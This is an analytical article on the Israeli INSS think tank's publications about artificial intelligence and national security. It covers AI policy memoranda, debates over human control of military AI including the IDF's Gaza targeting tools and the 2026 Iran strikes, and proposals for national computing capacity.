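# INSS publications on artificial intelligence and Israeli national security

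## The institute and its 2021 memorandum on AI

The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) is a policy research institute in Tel Aviv. It writes for Israel's decision makers, the defense establishment, academics and the general public, and its researchers have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2013. Israel is a small country with few natural resources. Its economy depends on high-tech, and its army relies on better technology to offset smaller numbers. INSS authors ask how the state should keep its technological advantage as AI spreads through weapons, intelligence work and industry, and they direct their recommendations to the government.

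INSS dates from 2006 and incorporates the older Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies. It is linked to Tel Aviv University, whose logo appears on the institute's website, but it is a public benefit company with its own trustees. Outside organizations and individuals support its research. INSS publications carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' alone.

Several of the institute's senior people are reserve officers, including its director, Major General Tamir Hayman. Liran Antebi, who wrote the 2021 memorandum on AI policy, had published on autonomous weapons before she began writing about AI as a whole. Inbar Dolinko, Antebi's co-author on other work, was a research assistant in the institute's program on advanced technologies. Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin have written for INSS on language models.

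The institute publishes in several series. A memorandum is a numbered, book-length study; Antebi's has twelve chapters. A policy paper is shorter and argues for a course of action on one problem. An INSS Insight is a brief comment on a current question; Sobelman and Genkin's *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?* (2025) is No. 2047.

### The government's plans

INSS authors were writing about AI while the government produced a series of plans for it. According to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the state's preparedness for the technology, the series began in May 2018, when the National Security Council, on the prime minister's directive, appointed Professors Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania to lead the drafting of a national plan. Hundreds of experts volunteered in 14 teams for about two years, and the final report of this "National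 Initiative" called for 10 billion new Israeli shekels. The report became public in September 2020, but no government forum with the authority to act on it ever discussed it.

A committee of the Telem Forum, led by Orna Berry, worked from February to December 2020. The forum is a voluntary framework in which defense, finance, higher-education and innovation bodies pool money for research infrastructure. The executive summary of the committee's report is available in English as the Telem Forum's *Bery Report* (2023). In August 2021 the government adopted the recommendations through Decision 212, which created the National AI Program, and gave the program about NIS 550 million for a first phase. Another NIS 500 million followed in February 2023. Together, the two sums were roughly a fifth of what the committee had requested.

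### How Antebi worked

Dolinko and Antebi's *Artificial Intelligence and Policy*, published in the INSS journal *Strategic Assessment* in January 2020, reviewed the existing research. They found that American think tanks led the field, and they divided the studies between researchers who wanted governments to prevent or prepare for the dangers of AI and those who wanted governments to invest so as to lead the international competition. They considered Israeli policy research thin for a country with an estimated 950 to 1,150 AI start-ups. They found only a short paper from the parliament's research center, a study by the Samuel Neaman Institute and the work of Ben-Israel and Matania, which was still in progress.

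INSS convened a committee of experts in 2019, which led to Antebi's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel* (2021), published as Memorandum 207. The Hebrew edition, Memorandum 205, came out in September 2020. Antebi drew on policy documents, academic research, interviews and the committee's discussions, which helped her compile the list of challenges and the recommendations.

She thanks twelve committee members by name. Four held military or government posts in the Ministry of Intelligence, the Prime Minister's Office, the telecommunications branch of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and the administration that develops weapons. Four worked at INSS, one of them as an intern. The other four were a retired colonel, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, a consultant and the head of AI at the company Matrix. The group was well placed to describe how security organizations hoard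 data and lose staff, and the memorandum is most specific on those points. Only two members came from private business, however, and no member's title suggests a background in law or ethics. The recommendations include no cost estimates and no record of which members disagreed with them.

### The argument from smallness

Antebi ties AI to the four pillars of Israel's security concept, which are deterrence, early warning, decisive defeat and defense. AI improves early warning, for example, by sifting large volumes of intelligence material, and it already supports defense as part of air-defense systems. She adds that Israel, whose economy depends on high-tech, cannot risk falling behind in a technology that other industries will come to need.

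Israel's small size also helps, in Antebi's account. Ministries, bases, universities and companies are close together, and their senior people know one another. Conscription and reserve duty move people and knowledge among them, a process she calls "double feeding". A recruit to Unit 8200, part of the army's intelligence branch, gets training and practical experience that few university graduates can match, leaves to found or join a company, and returns to the army for reserve service. But a small economy also has less money for its needs and fewer specialists, and the foreign technology giants with centers in Israel hire from the same pool. She concludes that the government cannot leave the field to market forces.

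Antebi's evidence that Israel leads in AI is uneven. She reports that the number of companies working on AI rose from 512 in 2014 to 1,150 in 2018, and that such companies raised about $2.25 billion in 2018. The 1,150 figure is the top of the range that she and Dolinko had given in INSS's 2020 review; using the bottom of the range, growth would be 86 percent instead of about 125. Her conclusion credits Israel with a relative advantage in AI, but her chapter on the Israeli industry says that it seems to have no special advantage in AI itself, only in related areas such as big data and hardware. She also cites a 2018 ranking by number of AI publications that put Iran 9th and Israel 46th of 152 countries, though a raw count of papers favors larger countries. Her recommendations depend less on Israel's lead than on its shortage of people and money, and the Berry committee agreed with her about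 the shortage.

### Four groups of challenges

Antebi divides the obstacles into technical ones, organizational ones, those of use, and those of security and policy.

One technical obstacle is that companies now do most AI development, whereas the army used to lead and companies adopted its inventions. The army has to adapt commercial products, often without the expertise to do so, and an algorithm that a company trained for civilian needs may give wrong results in military use. The other large difficulty is data. Security bodies often erase what their sensors record because storage is expensive. Secrecy prevents them from using outside clouds or each other's databases, and sometimes prevents sharing within a single organization. Most of the data they keep comes from quiet periods, so systems are trained on routine conditions and then have to work in a war. Antebi's remark that one or a few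 images cannot train an algorithm assumes a system built for a single task. Developers have since learned to train general models on broad data and adapt them with few examples, which eases this problem without solving it. INSS discussed this newer technology at a conference on generative AI, summarized in INSS (2023).

Her committee's experience shows most in the organizational group. Some security bodies had no budget for AI, partly because they expected to rely on later civilian products. They could not match private salaries, and they could not offer much of a career because secrecy stops staff from moving between organizations. Senior officials who approve purchases often did not know what AI could do, commanders were reluctant to act on a machine's analysis, and others feared for their jobs. Procurement took so long that start-ups without an administrative staff could hardly take part,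 and officials hesitated to sign with firms that might not exist in a few years. Companies feared losing intellectual property and that a product with a security label would fall under export controls.

Antebi's group on use covers unreliable behavior in unfamiliar surroundings, bias in the data, systems that act faster than their operators can follow, and the question of where a person must stay in control. Her group on security and policy ranges from the arms race and cyberattacks to unemployment and inequality. It also includes the risk that a force that depends on AI can fail all at once, so the army must pay for weapons, vehicles and communications that work without AI as well as for those that use it. She also expects that Israel may have to choose between the United States and China as a partner.

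### What the memorandum recommends

Antebi identifies national infrastructure and human resources as the urgent issues. Most of her list concerns how the state organizes itself, but it also covers computing capacity, Hebrew language processing and human supervision of weapons.

Antebi's top recommendation is a national strategy, with a body to manage it and a multi-year program, like Israel's for cybersecurity, to allocate resources and set priorities in research and staffing. The cyber model appeals to her because a national authority already oversees the emergency response team for computer incidents and coordinates with private companies. The analogy is limited because defending networks is a fairly distinct job that a government can give to a single agency, while AI affects the work of every ministry and every branch of the army. A central AI body would therefore need power over other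 organizations' budgets, and Antebi does not say how it would get that power.

On personnel, she wants the security organizations to stop managing their specialists separately. They would define common roles, standards and training, let people transfer between organizations, and fund incentives to recruit and keep specialists who would otherwise go to industry. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a specialist who can move between agencies has less reason to leave state service altogether. But the proposal is in tension with her own account of Israel's strength, because double feeding depends on trained people leaving the army for industry. If incentives keep them in the army, start-ups will have fewer specialists unless the total number grows.

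In the Telem Forum's report, the Berry committee traced the shortage to the universities, which had too few AI faculty to train people for their own needs, let alone for industry and defense. It proposed about 1,000 scholarships for master's and doctoral students at NIS 100,000 a year each, along with chairs and research grants to keep leading scientists. Antebi gives no figures, but she recommends investing in science, mathematics, engineering and problem-solving skills at school. She also wants defense bodies to join existing academic programs and set up competitions that introduce talented people to military problems.

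Staff without a technical background, including senior ranks, should also receive training. They need to know what AI can and cannot do, because they decide what to buy and whether to trust the output. This training is one of the cheaper items on the list, and it directly addresses the hesitation she describes among officials and commanders.

To share knowledge, Antebi proposes fixed mechanisms between the security organizations, an equivalent post such as "head of data science" in each of them, and a permanent forum where they would meet. Professionals at lower levels would exchange methods much as civilian programmers do, as far as secrecy allows. A separate national data strategy would widen the agencies' access to data and protect it. Budgets and staff are too limited for duplicate work. Secrecy is the difficulty, because agencies withhold data, algorithms and even results that an outsider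 could trace back to the sources, and Antebi names nobody with the authority to overrule them. In the chapter on challenges, she also warns that an attacker who finds one flaw in a common system can use it everywhere.

She recommends that the defense establishment build on existing commercial AI and immediately add AI to fields where Israel is already strong, especially unmanned aircraft, of which Israel was the world's leading exporter from 2005 to 2013. She also recommends that it do comprehensive research of its own, because academic studies are often theoretical or don't address the army's problems. This research would also help the army use commercial AI, since an army that does no research lacks the people to judge and adapt what it buys.

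Antebi recommends that Israel expand joint research with other countries, join or even lead a coalition of states in AI as it does in intelligence and air defense, and track foreign countries' and companies' capabilities to avoid being surprised. She also asks the government to review export standards and licenses to stop harmful sales while keeping industry strong. She offers no test for telling a harmful sale from a useful one, and a sale is often both. By her own account, Israel once sold drones to Russia in return for a promise not to supply Iran with S-300 anti-aircraft missiles.

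### Beside the Ben-Israel and Matania report

The National Initiative and the memorandum both treat technological strength as part of national security and call for a national plan, but they differ greatly in scale and purpose. Ben-Israel and Matania had the prime minister's mandate and hundreds of volunteers, and they produced a plan with projects, a budget and the target of placing Israel among the top five countries in core technologies. Their concern with resilience covered science, the economy and health as well as security, while Antebi deals mainly with what she calls the "hard" aspects of national security.

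She adds the view from inside the security organizations, including their contracts, career paths and deleted recordings. A government could carry out an entire NIS 10 billion program and still have agencies that do not share data. Many of her proposals for these organizations need authority and persistence more than money, and she notes that some would cost little.

### Reception and later policy

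There is little evidence of how the memorandum was received. The Berry committee's executive summary, in the Telem Forum's report, credits the work of the higher-education budgeting committee and of a National Initiative team on computing, and mentions "other works" without listing them. The State Comptroller reconstructed six years of decisions without mentioning INSS. RSIS's *Military Artificial Intelligence and Israel's National Security* (2022), a study from Singapore on nearly the same subject, opens its summary with the goal of a top-five place, the National Initiative's target.

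Governments later acted, slowly and in part, on some of Antebi's proposals. An innovation minister launched a national program in July 2022, but it stalled after the government changed. In November 2024 the State Comptroller found that Israel still had no long-term AI strategy and no body with overall responsibility, the two items that topped Antebi's list. *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2024), a chapter on Israeli defense AI, had reached a similar conclusion that July. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) followed in April 2025. A National AI Directorate now exists, and the cabinet unanimously approved its preliminary work plan, according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*.

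Results on talent were poor. The first phase of the National AI Program set aside NIS 62 million for human capital, of which the responsible bodies had committed NIS 34 million by the end of 2023, nearly all of it for academia. The State Comptroller counted about 50 scholarships, while the Berry committee had recommended 1,000. The scholarships cost NIS 10 million a year, a tenth of the recommended sum, so each cost at least twice what the committee had planned. No grants to hire new faculty went out. After the audit, the Ministry of Education announced plans to bring AI into the school curriculum, as the State Comptroller later noted. The audit's published findings do not cover personnel transfers or data sharing between security agencies, which are Antebi's most distinctive proposals.

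The dates make it unlikely that the memorandum caused the larger decisions. Ben-Israel and Matania had submitted their final draft in December 2019, and the Berry committee had a draft in August 2020, a month before the memorandum's Hebrew edition appeared. Antebi herself mentions that establishing an AI authority was already under discussion. Ideas may have reached the Telem Forum through her committee, since one member worked for the weapons administration, which belongs to the forum. It is at least as likely that the officials brought to INSS ideas their offices were already debating.

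INSS was more clearly involved in a project years later. Israel and the United States have agreed on plans for a joint center for AI and quantum science, to which each would contribute $20 million a year from 2026 through 2030. JNS's *Israel playing catch up in AI after two years of war* reports that Hayman, the institute's director, is one of the two people advancing the project. Antebi had recommended this kind of joint research, though nothing connects the center to her memorandum.

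## Military use of AI and human control

Two INSS authors have given different advice on how quickly the Israeli military should bring AI into its decisions. In the 2021 memorandum, Liran Antebi advised the defense establishment to favor systems that help people over systems that replace them until the technology had proved reliable. Hadas Lorber, who leads an INSS project on relations with the United States, argued in March 2026 that Israel should build AI into command, intelligence and planning throughout the military, as the Pentagon is doing. Between the two publications, Israel used AI to help find targets in Gaza. Lorber does not discuss this, although it is the country's most relevant experience.

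### Antebi's case for caution

Officers usually cannot find out how an AI system arrived at a recommendation. Antebi considers this a serious weakness in national security, where most problems have more than one solution and a commander has to compare the reasons for each. Better explanations would help only in part, because an explanation that satisfies researchers may be useless to an operator, and some systems work too fast for anyone to read one.

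Training on data from quiet periods is risky even for a single system, and two opposing systems trained on different data may also react to each other in ways neither side expects. Antebi distinguishes bias caused by too little data, which developers should fix, from bias that an enemy plants to deceive a system.

Armies want AI for its speed, but Antebi also considers speed a hazard. If machines on both sides respond almost instantly, commanders may lose track of events and therefore lose control of them, a situation strategists call "hyperwar". Keeping a person involved in decisions slows the system down, and she acknowledges that some of Israel's enemies will not do this.

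The law of war is hard to program because an attacker must tell civilians from fighters and weigh the expected harm against the military value of the target, which changes as the battle does. Antebi writes that this weighing is difficult for present autonomous weapons, and that it is unclear who should be prosecuted when such a weapon kills unlawfully. United Nations talks on these weapons began in 2014, but by 2020 the participating states had not agreed on a definition. Antebi expected conflicting interests to keep them from agreeing on rules. There was still no treaty in early 2026. *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*, an analysis by the British institute BISI, gives a November 2026 conference as the supposed deadline for an agreement that more than 120 states support.

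Israel is one of the states that could lose from a treaty limiting autonomous weapons. It makes the Harpy and the Harop, munitions that circle over an area until they find a target, and Antebi acknowledges that other countries regard them as autonomous weapons. She asks the government to examine which uses of AI it should try to limit by treaty and which limits it should try to prevent.

She therefore proposes national safeguards. She recommends that Israel write a code of ethics for AI in the security establishment, particularly for human-machine teams, and set up bodies to supervise safety. She also recommends that it decide which systems will keep human supervision, define the person's role in human-machine teams, and put that definition into procurement contracts.

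Antebi thinks it is better to trust a machine that statistically makes fewer errors than people do, even if nobody can explain its results, unless the state has decided on moral or legal grounds that a person must choose. Applying this test requires knowing the error rates of both the machine and the people it would replace. She does not say who should measure them or how large the machine's advantage would have to be.

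### The 2023 conference

Speakers at INSS's July 30, 2023 conference on generative AI worried more that the IDF was adopting AI too slowly. According to INSS's summary, they agreed that the IDF did not lead the country in AI as it did in cyber operations, and that companies were ahead even of Unit 8200. Besides the shortages of staff and infrastructure that Antebi had described, they blamed a large bureaucracy that prefers familiar structures. The IDF usually judges a new technology by measuring its likely benefit. This works badly for AI because much of the benefit appears only after an organization changes its procedures, and people resist such changes when nobody can show them the benefit.

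The speakers approved of the army's caution about depending on systems that an enemy could infiltrate, but they thought adoption was slow. They also thought Israel was behind other countries in dealing with the legal and moral conflicts that AI creates. Tamir Hayman, then the institute's managing director, warned that AI could disrupt the partly manned systems the IDF plans to fight with.

Two weeks earlier, The Japan Times (2023) had reported that the IDF was already using an AI system to recommend targets for airstrikes. Another model, Fire Factory, calculated munition loads, assigned thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and proposed a schedule. An IDF official said human operators approved each target and raid plan. The INSS summary contains nothing about either system. Although mistakes do the most harm in targeting, the IDF evidently adopted AI quickly for that purpose and slowly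 in general.

### Lorber's case for an "AI-first" military

Hadas Lorber's *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare* (2026) takes an American strategy as its model. Armed forces first used AI mostly to predict maintenance needs, analyze intelligence and do office work. The Pentagon now wants it at the core of the chain of command, intelligence and operational planning, because it assumes that the side that moves information fastest from sensor to commander will have the advantage. Under the strategy, the services must experiment faster with advanced models and remove bureaucratic barriers.

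The GenAI.mil platform is meant to give millions of soldiers and officials access to generative models on both classified and open networks. The strategy also sets up seven "pace-setting projects", and Fudan University lists Swarm Forge, Agent Network and Ender's Foundry among them. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, has argued that the department used too little AI in the past.

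Lorber wants Israel to integrate AI systematically instead of developing tools one at a time. She calls for more investment in data and computing power and closer ties among the military, the defense industry and civilian high-tech. She also recommends linking operational AI systems with those of the United States, and thinks Israel can help shape international standards for responsible use.

Lorber gives no evidence that Israel lacks a systematic approach, and there is some evidence that it has one. RSIS noted in 2022 that the IDF had just announced a data and AI strategy. A senior military official told Ynet that in Operation Roaring Lion, Israel's 2026 campaign against Iran, AI was part of command-and-control systems from the General Staff down and helped the air force plan strikes. The official said the IDF also used some "AI agents", programs that carry out complex tasks on their own.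 The official had an interest in presenting the army as advanced, but if the description is roughly right, the IDF was already doing much of what Lorber recommends.

Lorber and Antebi agree more than their tone suggests. Most of the uses that Lorber describes, such as combining intelligence sources or comparing courses of action, support a human decision, and Antebi would allow them. Antebi also wanted AI in unmanned aircraft immediately. But she wants proof of reliability before a machine replaces a person, and a decision in advance on which systems stay under supervision. Lorber would write the rules while introducing AI. She expects the boundary between human judgment and algorithmic support to become more flexible, and she names no decision that must stay with a person.

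### What the strikes on Iran can show

Lorber's case study is the American campaign against Iran in early 2026. Citing American media, she writes that US Central Command used AI systems, including Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, to analyze intelligence, identify targets and run simulations. Planners could ask the system "what if" questions and quickly compare several courses of action.

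Officials have confirmed part of this. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift large amounts of data in seconds, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. He added that people make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Cooper does not name Claude in the quoted remarks, so the evidence for its role in finding targets comes from press reports.

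The strongest claim for AI's effect comes from Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies war. He told Fortune (2026) that the strikes, which killed Iran's leader Ali Khamenei, would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in that way without AI. He inferred this from their speed and volume. But the United States also had Tomahawk missiles and stealth aircraft, as Lorber mentions, and nobody has published a comparison that separates AI's contribution from theirs.

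Lorber published on March 19, sixteen days after Fortune's article. By then there was evidence that the American military could use a commercial language model in a major campaign and that officers valued its speed, but no public evidence of how often the systems were wrong. Even a full record of the American experience might not apply well to Israel, since by Lorber's own account the doctrine builds on advantages particular to the United States, including its capital markets and decades of operational data. The case also groups very different uses of AI together. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, warns that attention to targeting obscures the use of AI in logistics, planning and coordination. An army could adopt many of those uses without giving AI any part in choosing whom to kill.

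### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which supplied the model in Lorber's case study, was meanwhile in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted Claude available for any lawful use. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It argued that AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance was illegitimate. Its argument about weapons is close to Antebi's condition that reliability should come first.

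Lorber writes that the Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". By the time her article appeared, the government had gone further. A Times of Israel blog by Yudilevich describes an order to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and a ban on military contractors doing business with it. Anthropic reportedly received the formal letter by March 5. According to news headlines collected by Best Practice AI, a federal judge, Rita Lin, later blocked the designation. Other companies were more accommodating. BISI reported that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification, while OpenAI and Google were still negotiating over classified work.

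The Jerusalem Post reported that war planners resisted an immediate cutoff because they had built Claude deeply into their work. This dependence matters more for Lorber's advice to Israel than the ethics of the dispute. A military that puts one company's model into its chain of command can lose the model in a disagreement over contract terms, and an ally that connects its own systems to that military takes on the same risk. Lorber recommends the connection without discussing this risk, but INSS's *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence* later treated access to advanced models as a strategic problem for Israel.

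### Target selection in Gaza

Israel's military use of AI began before the Iran campaign. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the IDF used in Gaza. Habsora ("the Gospel") lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people already marked, and a fourth tool uses mobile phones to monitor evacuation.

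Most of what the public knows about how officers used these tools comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported on them in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, using anonymous sources. His article *Lavender* begins with *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that the commander of Unit 8200 wrote under a pseudonym. The commander proposed a machine that would generate thousands of potential targets, and described people as a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets. Antebi also discussed human-machine teams in her memorandum, but she wanted the person to act as a check on the machine.

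Habsora could generate up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts had found about 50 a year, according to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute. At that rate, it would generate more than 700 times as many. At a conference covered in Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*, Antebi said that 12 days of fighting in 2021 yielded 200 "quality targets", which had once taken a year to find. The gap between the baselines of 50 and 200 a year shows how loosely people count targets, and neither figure measures how many were correct.

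In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, officers said they spent as little as 20 seconds approving a strike, although they knew that Lavender misidentified people in about 10 percent of cases. Many checked only that the target was a man. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Dehumanization of ISR* quotes a soldier as saying of the people his unit had marked, "We didn't go through them one by one".

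The IDF rejects the main allegations. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that Habsora only suggests objects for an analyst to study. It calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence and denies that the database is a list of operatives whom the army may attack. The IDF also says that the tools cannot be the sole basis for a target. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians in that case.

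These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe their practice. An analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds has formally made the decision. The accounts do conflict on civilian harm, which the IDF says it never assesses by category. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies in the NZ Herald, says the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member and far more for senior ones.

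### The case for and against

Critics of the systems argue that, even if no machine fires on its own, a human check loses its value when the machine produces more targets than people can examine, and that the person then mainly signs off on them. David Kovar, a specialist with US defense contracts, told The National in *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to verify that targets were legitimate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence suggests the systems' purpose is speed more than accuracy. *Algorithms of War* (2024), in the West Point law journal Articles of War, warns that if other states stay silent, these practices will spread through arms sales and military aid.

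Defenders of the tools reply that without them, people would work with less information. A small army facing tens of thousands of fighters who hide among civilians cannot read all its intelligence by hand, and the IDF says the tools reduce errors by bringing relevant material to the analyst. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security told the NZ Herald that technological superiority is what keeps Israel safe. The legal journal *JUSTICE* credits Israel's missile defenses, which use AI, with reducing civilian casualties from rocket fire. Israeli experts say the targeting tools are used only at the "very preliminary stages" of approving a target, according to *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Articles of War, 2024). People also set the policy on how many civilian deaths to accept. GRIP, which is critical of the systems, concedes that the destruction might have been the same without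 them.

The defenders' best argument is the one about policy, but it barely supports the claim that human control is a safeguard. If commanders chose the permissive rules, people were in control and still produced the result that critics object to.

Public evidence is not enough to determine how accurate the systems are. The 10 percent error figure comes from anonymous officers, and the many later articles that repeat it do not independently confirm it. According to The Sunday Guardian, Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men at one stage. An error rate of 10 percent across that list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though not all of them attacked. The IDF says the tools make analysis more precise, but it has published no error rates, review times or outside audit to support this. There is also no published error rate for analysts working without the tools, so nobody outside the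 military can apply Antebi's test of whether the machine makes fewer errors than a person.

The use of Habsora and Lavender in Gaza exposes a weakness in her main distinction, between systems that support people and systems that replace them. Both nominally support people, so they would satisfy her rule, but the officers' accounts suggest that support can turn into replacement without any change to the software. A list of supervised systems would not prevent this unless it also set a minimum for the time and information required for each approval. In 2021 she had worried about commanders who were reluctant to trust a machine's analysis, whereas the reported problem in Gaza was that they trusted it too readily. She did foresee that machines might outpace their operators.

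The same accounts are more damaging to Lorber's position. She counts a shorter path from sensor to commander as a gain, but some of the time the officers say they cut was for checking. Her hope that Israel will help write international standards also depends on other states believing Israel's account of its own practice, which is difficult while the figures stay secret.

### INSS's silence on Gaza, and the reception of the papers

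INSS appears to have published no study of Habsora or Lavender. Antebi's 2024 Hebrew chapter for the institute, *טכנולוגיות מתקדמות* ("Advanced Technologies"), treats the war in Ukraine as a testing ground for AI and drones. By the time she spoke at the Calcalist conference about Israel's targeting, she worked for a company and Tel Aviv University.

INSS recommended her memorandum as further reading after the 2023 conference, and *JUSTICE* cites *Embracing the Organized Mess*, which she wrote with Inbar Dolinko, in its discussion of the IDF's systems. Lorber's article does not refer to the memorandum and seems to have drawn no published response. Three days after it appeared, an IDF journal published *רעות, תעוזה ותחבולנות* ("Comradeship, Daring and Cunning") (2026), in which Major Kim Bar and a reserve colonel call for a new approach to building the force around AI. The interval is too short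 for Lorber's article to have prompted theirs, which suggests that officers were reaching similar conclusions on their own.

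## How much computing power should the state build?

Hadas Lorber asked for more investment in computing power without saying how much. Two other INSS authors, Sobelman and Genkin, had already called on Israel to acquire 1,289 petaflops for about NIS 4 billion in their Hebrew policy paper *The Artificial Intelligence Challenge* (January 2025). One petaflops is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Ten months later, after a government committee had proposed a much larger machine, they argued that the state should not build it.

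### Why they wanted a national target

Start-Up Nation Central, which promotes Israel's high-tech sector, had just ranked the country in the world's top ten by business investment in AI, while the State Comptroller's audit had found it falling in international AI rankings. Sobelman and Genkin think the investment figures are misleading, because private money goes mostly to applications that Israeli companies build on foreign firms' models. Such investment can grow while the country loses the ability to develop such models itself. They also suspect a bubble. About nine in ten technology ventures fail anyway, and a shortage of computing power could cause many of the others to fail too.

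Training a model, which means building it from data, takes large numbers of specialized chips working together. The authors would have private investors pay for products and the state provide this infrastructure. They argue that the government should work out how much computing power the country needs and make sure that someone can supply it, as it does with electricity. Many companies rent foreign computers, but the authors liken this to relying on others for water or food.

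The comparison with electricity works better for planning than for supply. A start-up can train its model on rented chips abroad and download the result, which is impossible with electricity. Electricity planners start from a forecast of demand. Sobelman and Genkin started from the goal of Israel being able to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) within three months, and did not estimate how much computing Israeli companies and universities would use.

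### The calculation

The government was then trying to buy a national supercomputer through a tender worth NIS 290 million, of which the winning company would pay 130 million. By the industry's rule of thumb, chips account for about 30 percent of a data center's cost, which would be roughly NIS 100 million. Sobelman and Genkin assumed that the winner would already have most of the other equipment and the staff, and could spend NIS 200 million on chips. That would buy about 1,500 H200s, then Nvidia's most advanced GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel). These would supply a total of 99 petaflops, enough to rank 13th in the world.

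But Israel could not get those chips. With the ones it could get, the same calculation gave 40.3 petaflops and 35th place, slightly behind a private machine that Nvidia already ran in Israel.

The paper's target is 13 times the 99 petaflops and about three-quarters of the speed of the world's fastest listed computer at the time. At 0.066 petaflops a chip, it would take some 19,500 H200s. The paper also gives the target as 304.5 million units of "total processing power", the measure that American export rules used. The American limit for Israel was 790 million units, or about 50,000 H200s. By this measure the target is about 19,300 chips, or 39 percent of the limit, which the paper rounds up to "slightly less than half".

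Multiplying the tender's budget by 13 gives NIS 3.8 billion, close to their estimate of NIS 4 billion, so they seem to have assumed, as they did for the tender, that much of the data center already exists. At their assumed price of about NIS 133,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost NIS 2.6 billion. If chips made up the usual 30 percent of the total cost, the total would be about NIS 8.6 billion.

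The authors also wrongly describe NIS 4 billion as about half a percent of national output, which would put Israel's output at NIS 800 billion. According to CTech's *60,000 GPUs and global talent*, the Nagel Committee later described its budget of NIS 25 billion over five years as 0.25 percent of output. That makes sense only as an annual share, and it implies an output of about NIS 2 trillion, of which NIS 4 billion is 0.2 percent. The mistake weakens the authors' own case by making the project look more burdensome than it is. It matters more for upkeep, which they expected to rise to about 1.75 percent of output. That would be NIS 35 billion, or NIS 14 billion if output were as small as their first percentage implies. They do not say whether the upkeep figure is yearly.

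They also don't show how they got from training a frontier model in three months to 1,289 petaflops, since they name no model and no number of operations. They cite an estimate that the computing such models require quadruples each year. At that rate, a machine that could train a frontier model in three months in January 2025 would need a year for one of January 2026 and four years for one of January 2027. Yet they expected the machine to put Israel in a leading position by the end of 2027 and keep it competitive until 2030, which only the rising upkeep could achieve. They concede that training foundation models, the general models that others adapt, may be beyond Israel's means without partners, which makes their choice of target odd.

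### The American cap and the Knesset debate

President Joe Biden's administration announced the export limit on January 13, 2025, two days before the paper's date. Sobelman presented the target to a parliamentary subcommittee on AI on January 15, as recorded in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 9 מישיבת ועדת משנה של ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025). Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told the members that 18 close allies could buy chips freely, about 25 countries could buy none, and some 150 others, including Israel, faced quotas. Israel could double its quota of 50,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington.

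Some Israelis hoped that the next president would cancel the limits. Sobelman said he did not know the basis for those hopes, and that even a cancellation would be no reason to relax. Donald Trump's administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with it, so the cap never restricted Israeli purchases. The authors' recommendation that Israel join the top tier of allies by the end of 2026 therefore lost its purpose, but their computing target did not depend on the cap.

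Ziv Katzir, who headed the National AI Program, rejected the target at the same session. He said that 50,000 new chips were eight to ten times what Israel used in a year. He thought Israel needed computers among the world's top 50, because moving from there into the top 10 would cost about ten times as much and bring little benefit. He also argued that fewer users need bigger machines, and that the planned national computer, with about 2,000 processors, suited the thousands of Israeli companies building applications. For comparison, he said that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 15,000 chips, a number another speaker disputed.

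Katzir's point about users is stronger because it concerns demand, which the policy paper leaves out. But he had no firm count either. Eliabayev told the subcommittee that nobody knew how many GPUs Israel had. Sahar Millis, who runs an AI company, said that fewer than 100 people in the country could manage a cluster of 15,000 GPUs. If that is roughly right, Israel would have struggled to run the INSS machine even after paying for it.

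The subcommittee's chair, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, sided with Sobelman. In her conclusions, she called on the government to adopt the INSS target and its price. A National Security Council official also invited the institute to help him prepare recommendations for the prime minister.

### The Nagel Committee's machine

In April 2025, Benjamin Netanyahu's government set up a committee under Yaakov Nagel, a former national security adviser, to design an AI body for the Prime Minister's Office and give it a strategy and a first work plan. The committee submitted its report on August 4, according to The Jerusalem Post. It recommended spending NIS 25 billion over five years, including NIS 18 billion for about 60,000 GPUs and the data centers to run them.

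The committee expected the leaders in AI to determine the world's political and economic structure, and noted that Israel has usually relied on a technological edge. It concluded that "leadership in artificial intelligence is not a strategic option but an existential necessity". The members wanted the machine by the end of 2029, for at least 50 research groups and 100 companies. The state would own it to keep it running in a crisis and to protect sensitive data. They also wanted Israel to rank among the top five countries in the Global AI Index, which the British company Tortoise Media publishes.

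The price comes to NIS 300,000 per GPU, about 50% more than the INSS target implied, but it includes several years of maintenance. The members expected the whole program to pay for itself "many times over". CTech found no footnotes in the report and no cost-benefit analysis to support this expectation.

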